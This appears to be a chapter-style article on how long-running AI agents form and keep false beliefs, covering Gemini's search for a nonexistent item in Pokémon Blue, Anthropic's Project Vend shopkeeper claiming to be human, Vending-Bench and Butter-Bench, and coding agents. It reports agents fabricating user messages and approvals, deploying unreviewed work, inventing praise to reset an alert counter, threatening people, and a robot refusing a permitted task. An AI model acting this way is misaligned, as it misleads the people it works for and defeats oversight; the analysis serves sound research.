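where *L* is the length of those replies compared with the average, and λ and τ are numbers that the developer chooses. A higher λ puts more weight on saving tokens. With suitable settings, the filter kept more than 99% of the performance of always using the full conversation, with 87% of the tokens. That is a small saving, and the classifier needs training data in which a judge has compared both kinds of response.

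The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to gather everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a fresh chat. The user should read that summary first, because the model may have mixed in its own assumptions. A fresh chat loses any useful work and the record of what has failed, so the model may make the same mistake again. Starting over may not remove an agent's mistake, because the agent may have saved it in notes that it will read later.

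## Gemini in Pokémon Blue: false beliefs written into the agent's notes

Agents that work for days keep several copies of what they believe, because their harness saves goals and summaries and puts them back into the context. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in the video game Pokémon Blue looking for an item that isn't in the game, partly because its own notes kept putting the false belief back into its context.

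In Pokémon Blue, the player walks from town to town, catching creatures called Pokémon and training them to fight. To win, the player must beat eight gym leaders, who each award a badge, and then the champion. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini's attempt on March 28, 2025, under the name Gemini Plays Pokémon. Google later analysed the stream in a technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

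### How the agent kept its notes

On each turn (one new game state and the model's response), the harness gave the model a screenshot and some data from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of the team. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, so it relied mostly on the data. It played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) treats this as an example of how much an agent depends on what its developer puts in the context.

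The harness also kept a map that filled in as the agent explored, with a count of visits to each tile. Software wrote this map from the game's own data, so the model could misread it but couldn't add anything false to it. The rest of the agent's memory was text that Gemini had written:

- a list of goals, with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary one, plus others for things like exploration and contingency plans
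- a summary every 100 turns, which replaced the record of those turns
- a further compression of the existing summaries every 1,000 turns
- comments from a second copy of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, which looked at the same context every 25 turns, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

These were the agent's only notes. In June 2025, Zhang was still considering whether to add a separate notepad, according to the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

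### The search for tea

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way. The player has to buy fresh water, soda pop or lemonade from a vending machine and give it to him. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants TEA, an item that doesn't exist in the original game.

Gemini apparently had information about the remakes from its training data and mixed up the two versions. The Gemini Team reports that the agent concluded several times that it had to get the TEA, and that it spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

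Mixing up two versions of a game is an ordinary mistake, and a person could easily make it. It is harder to explain why the mistake lasted so long. The Gemini Team doesn't reproduce the agent's notes from this episode, but the design of the harness suggests how it could have happened. Suppose the agent meets the guard on turn 1,010:

| Turn | What happens | What the context then contains |
|---|---|---|
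| 1,010 | The guard mentions his thirst. The model remembers the TEA and makes it the primary goal. | The guard's words and the goal "get TEA for the guard" |
| 1,025 | The critic reads the goal and suggests where to look. | The goal, plus advice that takes the TEA for granted |
| 1,100 | A summary replaces the earlier turns. | "The guard wants TEA. Not found yet." |
| 2,000 | The harness compresses the summaries again. | "Must find TEA to get past the guard." |

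By turn 1,100, the model has read the goal about 90 times. The summary has replaced the guard's own words, which fit any drink, with a false statement about what he wants. Nothing in the context shows that the idea came from the model's memory of a different game. Any initial doubt the model had is also lost, although an explicit belief state could have preserved it.

The Gemini Team calls this *context poisoning*, in which false information about the game state gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to remove. Correcting one copy may not be enough. If the model drops the goal but the claim that the guard wants TEA remains in the summary, the model can read it there and set the same goal again.

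Context poisoning gives self-delusion more chances to do harm. When the model in the earlier example guessed "Maxwell" as the author of a paper, the guess appeared in the context once, whereas here the harness repeatedly presents the agent's guess as its current goal.

The failed searches should have made the model doubt that the TEA existed, but perhaps only slowly. Suppose an ideal reasoner is 90% sure that the item exists and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of 50 places. After searching *n* of them without success, its belief should be

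> P(TEA exists) = 0.9 × (1 − *n*/50) / (0.9 × (1 − *n*/50) + 0.1)

This comes to 88% after 10 searches and is still 64% after 40. A long search can therefore be reasonable if the starting belief is strong enough. But the agent could have easily tested that belief by offering the guard a different drink. Patience also doesn't explain why the agent tried to give him the TEA, which it can't have had.

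### Strange plans and an unreliable critic

Other false beliefs led to stranger plans. When a guard blocked an entrance, the agent considered entering a house and coming back out in the hope that he would move. The Gemini Team calls such ideas "obviously nonsensical to a human", which seems a little harsh, because leaving an area and returning does reset the characters in many games. The problem is that a poisoned context can make the model repeat such an idea after it has failed.

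The agent also sometimes lost on purpose to get out of places instead of trying to leave on foot. If every Pokémon in the team faints, the player "blacks out", loses half their money and reappears at the nearest Pokémon Center, where Pokémon can recover. If the agent's notes wrongly recorded that there was no way out, blacking out would be a sensible choice, and someone reviewing only that decision would find nothing wrong with it. They would have to check the notes against the map to find the error.

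Guidance Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but the Gemini Team lists it, along with the goals, as a cause of the agent's fixations. It received the same context as the player, including the false statements. It was also the same model with the same training, so it was likely to confuse the same games. Its comments included a "walkthrough" of what to do next, which Zhang's page describes as coming from the model's training data and often wrong or incomplete. The player could then treat its own mistake, repeated by Guidance Gemini, as independent advice.

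A critic that could see only the game's data and the latest goal might do better, because it would have to check whether the data supported the goal. Nobody tested this version on the stream.

The agent needed the goals to finish the game, so deleting them would not have been a good solution. In a run where Gemini had chosen a fire-type Pokémon, it lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses water types. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, and won the rematch. To the model, a day of training probably looks much like a day of searching for TEA, because in both cases the notes contain a goal and many turns in which the agent hasn't reached it.

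Keeping the full history instead of summaries had its own drawback, because the agent tended to repeat actions from its history rather than make new plans when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The Gemini Team describes this as anecdotal, but it resembles the copying in the experiments on self-conditioning. Summaries remove the old actions that a model might copy, but they also remove the original observations the model needs to discover that a summary is wrong.

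### The second run

Gemini finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Zhang started a second run on May 22, and this time told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events, item locations and where to find Pokémon.

The Gemini Team thinks telling the agent to ignore its memory worked at least partly, because the agent avoided several hallucinations from other games. But the instruction may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge, which could have hurt its play "in a few critical places". This is hard to avoid. The model can't use memory alone to separate its information about the TEA, which is wrong for this game, from its information about the gym leaders, which is right, so the instruction applies to both.

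The second run took 406.5 hours, almost exactly half as long. It is tempting to credit the new instruction, but much else had changed as well:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, from March | Preview, from May |
| Harness | Zhang changed it during the run | Fixed |
| Help from the developer | Occasional | None |
| Told to play as a newcomer | No | Yes |
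| Attempts needed in the Safari Zone, an area with a limit on steps | 17 | 5 |
| Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional cave | Skipped | Completed |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

For example, Zhang added a tool for boulder puzzles during the first run, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave and was making slow progress on the others. The second run had the tool from the start. Zhang also told the first agent that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The second agent's route went through the Seafoam Islands, which made it harder in one respect, so the route doesn't explain why that agent was faster.

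Luck could also account for some of the difference, since there was only one run of each kind. Measuring the effect of the instruction would require several runs with it and several without it, using the same model and harness. At 400 hours a run, that would be slow. A faster test would start many short runs from a game saved just before the guard and count how often the agent looked for TEA.

The instruction may not have reached every part of the agent. Zhang's page, which covers the second run, still describes the critic's walkthrough as coming from training data. If the critic had no matching instruction, it could have reintroduced the knowledge the player had been told to ignore.

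### Other models in other harnesses

Viewers compared Gemini with Claude, which was playing the nearly identical Pokémon Red on another stream. When Julian Bradshaw wrote *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in about 215,000. But the two agents had different tools and received different information, and Zhang asked viewers not to treat the streams as a benchmark.

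Better comparisons change only the model or only the harness. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes racing the two models in the same harness on a later game. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. This was a single race, but the gap is so large that luck is unlikely to explain it.

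In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tested both factors on another game, Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. In their own harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished this part in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished every time, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

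The harness mattered at least as much. Without one, leading models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues also tried commercial coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and added tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding paths. These agents often made wrong assumptions about their progress in the game, although the same models did well in the specialised harness.

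Karten and colleagues think the programming harnesses lacked robust long-term memory and detailed plans that the agent kept revising. They also credit their own critic with helping the agent recover from errors, and say the Claude, GPT and Gemini streams had no explicit way to evaluate their decisions. But Zhang's harness did have a critic, and it sometimes made things worse. Comparing the specialised harness with the programming harnesses doesn't show whether a critic helps, because their tools and memory also differed.

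Context poisoning also affects other models. Karten and colleagues noticed "memory corruption cascades" in Claude models, which followed wrong paths for a long time once false information had entered the context. GPT models tended to stick to poor plans for hours or days, while Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals. These are general impressions rather than counts, and the Gemini that kept looking for TEA behaved more like the description of Claude or GPT. The descriptions are probably more useful as a list of failures that can occur in any of these agents than as a guide to each company's models.

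Newer models seem to keep better notes. An Anthropic article on harness design, quoted by Qingze Hu (2026) in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, compares two Claude models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had three badges and had organised its notes into folders containing ten files, including one with lessons from its own failures. Organised notes can still be false, and a false lesson saved from one attempt can mislead the model in the next.

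### Claude Fable 5 and the game it already knew

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed with "a minimal, vision-only harness". The model played from screenshots, without a map, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the same game even with extra tools. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, the Claude model on the 2025 stream needed an overlay on the picture to understand the game and still failed to finish Pokémon Red.

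Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost, so Hu built a similar harness and tried to replicate the result. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the history. Fable 5 won the first of the eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and Hu stopped the run at turn 2,000. The run confirms that the model can play from screenshots, but it is a single run through a small part of the game.

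The reasoning logs showed that the model was using information that wasn't in the screenshots. On turn 78, it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose the Pokémon Charmander and challenge it to a battle, and that it should then go to Viridian City and collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop. None of this had appeared in the game yet. The shop clerk handed over the parcel on turn 219.

Hu had instructed the model, in capital letters, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but it recalled details of them anyway. Telling a model to trust the screen over its memory doesn't make it forget, which may explain why the similar instruction to Gemini worked only partly. In Hu's run, the memories did little harm because they were right and the model checked them. For example, it wrote down that the rival would choose Charmander, and went on with its plan after seeing him do so.

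To test how much the memory helped, Hu ran Fable 5 in the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. It played for 763 turns, with several restarts, and never crossed Route 29, an early stretch of road. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how well it remembers the game rather than on how well it sees.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Fable 5 had the right destination in Crystal and correctly inferred that it could jump down the ledges on the road but not climb them. It didn't find a way through, but either a better memory of the road or better vision could have helped it find one. Crystal is also an older game with a smaller picture. The parcel is stronger evidence, because the model can't have read the parcel's name on the screen before anyone in the game had mentioned it.

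FireRed is also one of the two remakes in which the TEA exists. A model that relies on its memory of the TEA will be right about the guard in FireRed and wrong in Blue, even if it plays and reasons equally well in both. Finishing FireRed therefore can't show whether Fable 5 would have avoided Gemini's mistake. Hu proposes testing the model on an altered map, where a remembered route would lead it the wrong way. The guard in Pokémon Blue already provides a small test of this kind, because remembering the TEA would mislead the model there.

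### Notes in a simple harness

Between Gemini's first run in 2025 and Fable 5's in 2026, models took over much of the work that harnesses used to do, such as reading the screen and finding a path. But a harness for a long game still has to store notes, because the full history won't fit in the context window. Hu's harness kept the summaries and notes but left out the map, the game data and the critic.

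In an early run, context poisoning began when a small model on Hu's own computer wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. The model treated the note as true for more than 1,800 turns, despite receiving a new screenshot on each one, until Hu gave up on the run. It could have disproved the note by pressing a few buttons and looking at the result, whereas Gemini's false belief was hard to disprove because the TEA might have been in the next town.

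Hu then added a rule to the instructions saying that notes are the model's own past guesses, and that if it has written that the game is frozen, it should look at the screen again and try something. Fable 5 had this rule and didn't get trapped, but it is also a much stronger model, and Hu didn't test it without the rule. Fable 5 also benefited from trusting its notes. Early in the game, it bumped into a ledge, found the gap and wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downward. That note was kept through dozens of summaries, and the model never tried to climb a ledge again.

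## The shopkeeper that said it wore a blazer, and whether a body would help

In the Pokémon runs, software could read the true state of the game and put it in the agent's context. An agent that runs a real shop learns what is on the shelves and who is coming to restock them only when a person or a tool reports it in writing. In the spring of 2025, one such agent spent part of two days writing as if it were a person in a blazer. Of all the cases, this one should be the most likely to support the idea that language models lose track of their surroundings because they have no body.

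### A shop in an office

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. It chose what to stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could search the web and write emails to order goods or ask for restocking, but the email tool couldn't reach the outside world. Claudius didn't know that Andon Labs was playing the wholesalers. Andon Labs also sent people to fill the shelves.

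The shop's full history would not have fitted in the context window, so Claudius kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a sentence from its instructions: "You are the owner of a vending machine". In another line, Claudius was told that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work on its behalf.

Claudius made plenty of ordinary mistakes, and the shop lost money. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, then offered them again within days.

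### March 31 to April 1

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Neither Sarah nor the conversation existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. From then on, Claudius wrote as though it were human.

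The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie", as quoted in The Decoder. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

At some point Claudius worked out that the date was April 1. Its notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic security supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

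Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack. But Anthropic doesn't present this as the cause, and we can't tell from one episode how often the same thing would happen if the shop were restarted from the same afternoon.

The conversation with Sarah is a clear case of hallucinated context, like the user messages that coding agents sometimes invent. The later claims could have followed from the earlier ones, since someone who signs a contract in person has a body, and someone with a body who delivers goods to an office wears clothes. This would be self-delusion, as with the guessed author. The transcript makes this reading plausible, but no one tested it.

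People told Claudius twice that these claims were wrong, and their messages were in its context. It answered the first correction with a threat and the second with emails to security. It recovered only after it had invented a story that fitted both its own claims and the corrections. That story was also false, so when Claudius returned to normal, its notes included a meeting that never took place.

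### Deliveries that hadn't come yet

Andon Labs had already seen agents break down in a simulated shop. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), nine models each ran a vending machine five times. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods by email and asks a second agent to do the physical work. At each step, it sees the last 30,000 tokens of its history and can store notes about anything older. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

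Most breakdowns began after a supplier confirmed an order and gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to put them in the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting for the delivery email or checking the inventory again that evening would have solved the problem. Instead, the models often responded as if something had gone badly wrong.

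In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model also misread the rules to mean that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it had closed the shop. The shop was still open, so the $2 fee continued, and Sonnet reported the fee to the FBI as an "automated cyber financial crime". When the harness reminded it to continue, it replied that the business was dead.

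Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats every day, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. The goods had come, but Haiku had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. In o3-mini's worst run, the same mistake about a delivery led the model to start writing "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day" instead of calling the tool that would do it. It failed to call a tool properly for about 1,300 messages. The failures may have continued for so long because each failed message stayed in the model's context for a while as an example of how to answer the next one.

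The initial belief was reasonable, because an email had named the day. It became stale once the restocking failed and the model looked for another explanation. Sonnet's belief that the shop had closed was less reasonable from the start, because Sonnet's only evidence was its own announcement. The model treated the continuing fee as proof of theft rather than as a sign that the shop was still open.

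One run did recover. Early on, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and wrote hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. Then it reread an old delivery email, which showed a date later than its attempt to restock. It had the second agent try again and made some sales.

### Was the context too full?

A model might break down because its context fills up. To check this, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its history reached the 30,000-token limit, both averaged over five runs.

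| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context can't be the only explanation.

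The correlation is weak support for this because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, it rises to 0.81, but even that wouldn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns. A model that uses many messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the 2,000-message limit, so both of its numbers will tend to be low.

The gaps between the two columns are better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. The memory limit was also far below the capacity of these models, which can take in at least 100,000 tokens. Length may still play some part, since GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memory limits when Backlund and Petersson tested several.

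### What changed in phase two

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept running the real shop with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius also got customer records, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and tools for collecting payment in advance and setting reminders. Money-losing weeks became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

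Some of the biggest gains came from making Claudius follow procedures. In the first phase, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius often replied with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it had to look up prices and delivery times before answering. Its answers became less attractive to customers but more accurate, because it based them on what it had just read.

A manager was less useful. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which was also a problem with the critic in Pokémon. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".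 More forceful prompts eventually stopped this.

Claudius could still lose track of what was going on. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one suggestion, and Claudius accepted it. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a boss, and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new CEO. Anthropic doesn't describe another period in which Claudius claimed to be human, but the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, so it isn't clear what accounts for the improvement.

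### A simulated year

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may cheat, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra starts with $500 and ends the year with $15,515 on average.

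Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that is strong elsewhere can still do poorly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

These scores aren't comparable with those from the first version, because the new harness has better tools for notes and reminders and clearer instructions about what counts. Models also still make small errors about the state of the business. Andon Labs found that they misremember prices so often that it didn't count a false price as a lie unless the true one was in the context or the reasoning showed that the model had made it up on purpose. But the leading models can make such errors without abandoning the shop. They do this without a camera or hands, in a simulation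 that gives them everything they need to know as text.

### The case for a body

Yann LeCun presented his argument about compounding errors, discussed earlier with the running sum, in a 2023 debate on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. He argued that they do. In his view, most of what people and animals know was never in words. Long before a baby can read, it learns that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden. People who write about the world assume their readers already know this, so a model that learns mainly from text gets only a shallow version of it.

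In 2024, LeCun put a number on the difference. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second:

> 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

LeCun put the text used to train the largest language models at about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, less than a fiftieth of his figure for what a child takes in through vision. Bytes are a crude measure, because one second of vision is usually much like the next, but the child also learns from what happens when it pushes things. In late 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company for AI that understands the physical world. He listed persistent memory as a separate aim, which suggests he doesn't expect a grasp of physics to solve everything.

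Others have made similar claims about robots. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) says that language models "lack an embodied understanding of the physical world", and cites an earlier benchmark in which the models failed to keep track of tasks or recover from errors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, went further: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

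The case of Claudius gives this view some support. People don't have to remember instructions to know whether they have a body, and they could hardly be wrong about wearing a tie. A human shopkeeper would also see that the shelf was empty without deciding to check.

The opposing view is that the fault lies in how models keep track of a situation, and that better training or a better harness can fix it. Models make the same sort of error in non-physical tasks, such as adding up numbers. They also often fail to use knowledge they have, as in the car wash question. The agents in Vending-Bench could have learned the truth about a delivery by checking the inventory, and Claudius had been told that it wasn't human, both in its instructions and by its customers. The procedures in phase two and the steady year-long runs in the newer simulation fit this view, because those agents had no bodies.

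People disagree partly because "having a body" can mean either having sensors that detect the current surroundings or having learned about the world by moving through it. A person who steers a robot from a desk sees only what the robot's camera shows, but has a lifetime of bodily experience. A language model connected to the same robot gets the same pictures without that experience.

### Passing the butter

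*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison directly. Six models controlled a small wheeled robot in an office, using its camera and laser scanner. The model chose actions such as driving a short distance, turning or going to a point on a map, and the robot's own software handled the details. The model received pictures at the start and end of every movement and once a second in between, so it got new information even when it hadn't requested any.

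Each model tried six tasks connected with delivering butter, five times each. Three people also did the tasks from a web page, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the office. They succeeded 95% of the time on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40%.

In one task, the robot had to bring butter to someone who had left the spot marked on the map. To pass, the model had to ask where the person was or keep looking. Every model failed in every attempt, while the human participants always passed. The models seem to have kept believing the person was at the marked spot even though a camera showed them the room, but a model that noticed the person was missing and didn't mention it would also have failed.

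Claude Opus 4.1 got lost while trying to look at a paper bag, even though it received pictures after each turn and had a complete record of its turns. It turned 45 degrees to the right, then 90 degrees to the left twice, then wrote "I'm lost!" and decided to return to base. Adding up the turns would have shown that it was facing 135 degrees to the left of where it started.

A stranger failure happened while the researchers were still building the test. The robot's battery was running low and its charging dock wasn't working. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept getting the same message telling it to return to the dock. Its first replies sensibly gave the battery level as 19% and recommended that someone check the dock. By the 21st attempt, it was writing mock error messages about a system meltdown. The 23rd reply was a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety",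 and the 25th was a musical.

Sonnet 3.5 gave the same battery level and voltage in one reply after another, so the sensors weren't at fault. The dock was broken, so the model could have done little about the failures. The main change between attempts was the growing number of its own replies in the context, which it had begun to number as loops. This is consistent with a model continuing a pattern in its context, with each reply a bit more extravagant than the last. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behavior in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failure but went no further, even though it had no more bodily experience than Sonnet 3.5.

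Models connected to a body also made mistakes about what kind of body it was. One drove toward the stairs until the researchers told it that it was a wheeled robot. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions said that people would put things on its tray.

### A humanoid, a year later

Models have become much better at controlling robots since then. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and could save only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout, and started each one with only those files.

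GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and Astra got everything right on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry stayed in the washing machine.

The dish and laundry tasks are the best recent evidence for the embodiment side, because handling a wet plate teaches things about gripping that are hard to write down. But failing to place a plate in the rack is different from wrongly believing it is already there. The scores measure only how often the models failed, so they don't show how often the models were wrong about the state of the room.

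Models are improving just as rapidly at controlling real robots. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In two months, the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

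Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, come closer to testing whether models keep track of where they are. They let models steer a four-legged robot with simple commands, while a separate controller moved its legs and a camera sent occasional pictures. In one of the eleven tasks, the robot follows markers to a goal, the markers vanish, and the model has to steer it back. In another, something silently distorts the model's commands, and the model has to notice and compensate. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across all the tasks. Berman and colleagues report that models still fail when they need a stable memory of a place or have to work out their own position.

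A camera shows where the robot is looking now, but the model still has to combine that with where the robot has been. Some of this ability seems to improve with ordinary training. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on a task where the robot turned less than the model had ordered, and the model had to notice this in the next picture and correct it. But when invisible walls blocked the way to a goal the model could see, Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. The camera view is misleading in that task, so the model has to learn from bumping into things.

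### Sensors or experience

The two Andon Labs benchmarks with human participants make it possible to compare the two meanings of having a body:

| Who did the task | Sensors in the environment | Learned through a body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in Vending-Bench | No | Yes | $844 in the only run |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vending-Bench | No | No | $2,218 on average, $476 in the worst run |
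| People in Butter-Bench | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Butter-Bench | Yes | No | 40% |

The person in Vending-Bench worked through the same chat window as the models, with no sensors to observe the vending machine, and still kept the business going, although one run is little evidence of how often people would fail. In Butter-Bench, people and models received the same pictures, and the models did far worse. Both results suggest that a lack of sensors isn't the only reason agents lose track of things.

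These results are weaker evidence on whether an agent needs to have learned through a body. The human participants had, but they also differ from a language model in almost every other way, including how their memory works. The best evidence comes from comparing models with each other. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google tuned for reasoning about robots and physical space, scored 27% in Butter-Bench, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found something similar on a wider set of robot tests, where general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed to control robots.

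Neither comparison isolates the effect of physical experience. Sharrock and colleagues point out that Gemini ER 1.5 may derive from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, and general language models are often much larger than dedicated robot controllers. Training on robot data is also very different from four years of handling physical objects. A fair test would need two models of the same size with the same text training, only one of which had also learned by acting in the physical world. Both would run the same text-only shop, and the test would count how often each assumed that a delivery had come and record what it did when the shelf turned out to be empty.

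## Coding agents that write the user's replies and the tools' results

Anthropic never found out why Claudius invented its conversation with Sarah. Coding agents sometimes invent messages too, but these cases are easier to investigate because the harness keeps a log of the session. In 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported agents that wrote instructions to themselves and attributed them to the user, and agents that described the output of commands that never ran.

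### Orders that nobody gave

Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five bad typos, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had done this, the agent replied that Dwyer had written the instruction. It then fixed the typos and republished the article, so little harm was done.

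Dwyer had also asked for cheap flights. The agent failed to find prices for some routes and asked whether to run the search again. It then wrote Dwyer's reply itself, saying that the results were enough, that an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg looked like the best deal, and that "I", meaning Dwyer, would check the missing routes by hand.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up from April, includes similar stories from other users. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given that instruction. Another asked "Shall I commit this progress?" (save the changes to the project's history) and treated its own question as the user's approval.

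Agents also write user messages when no user is present. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Edward James Young describes agents that ran in a loop to monitor the training of AI models. Between checks, an agent sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" that told it to monitor differently, and then made the change. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

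Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar case with a newer model. Fable 5.1 was supposed to count how many alerts in a row had received no human response, and to reset the counter when a person responded. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

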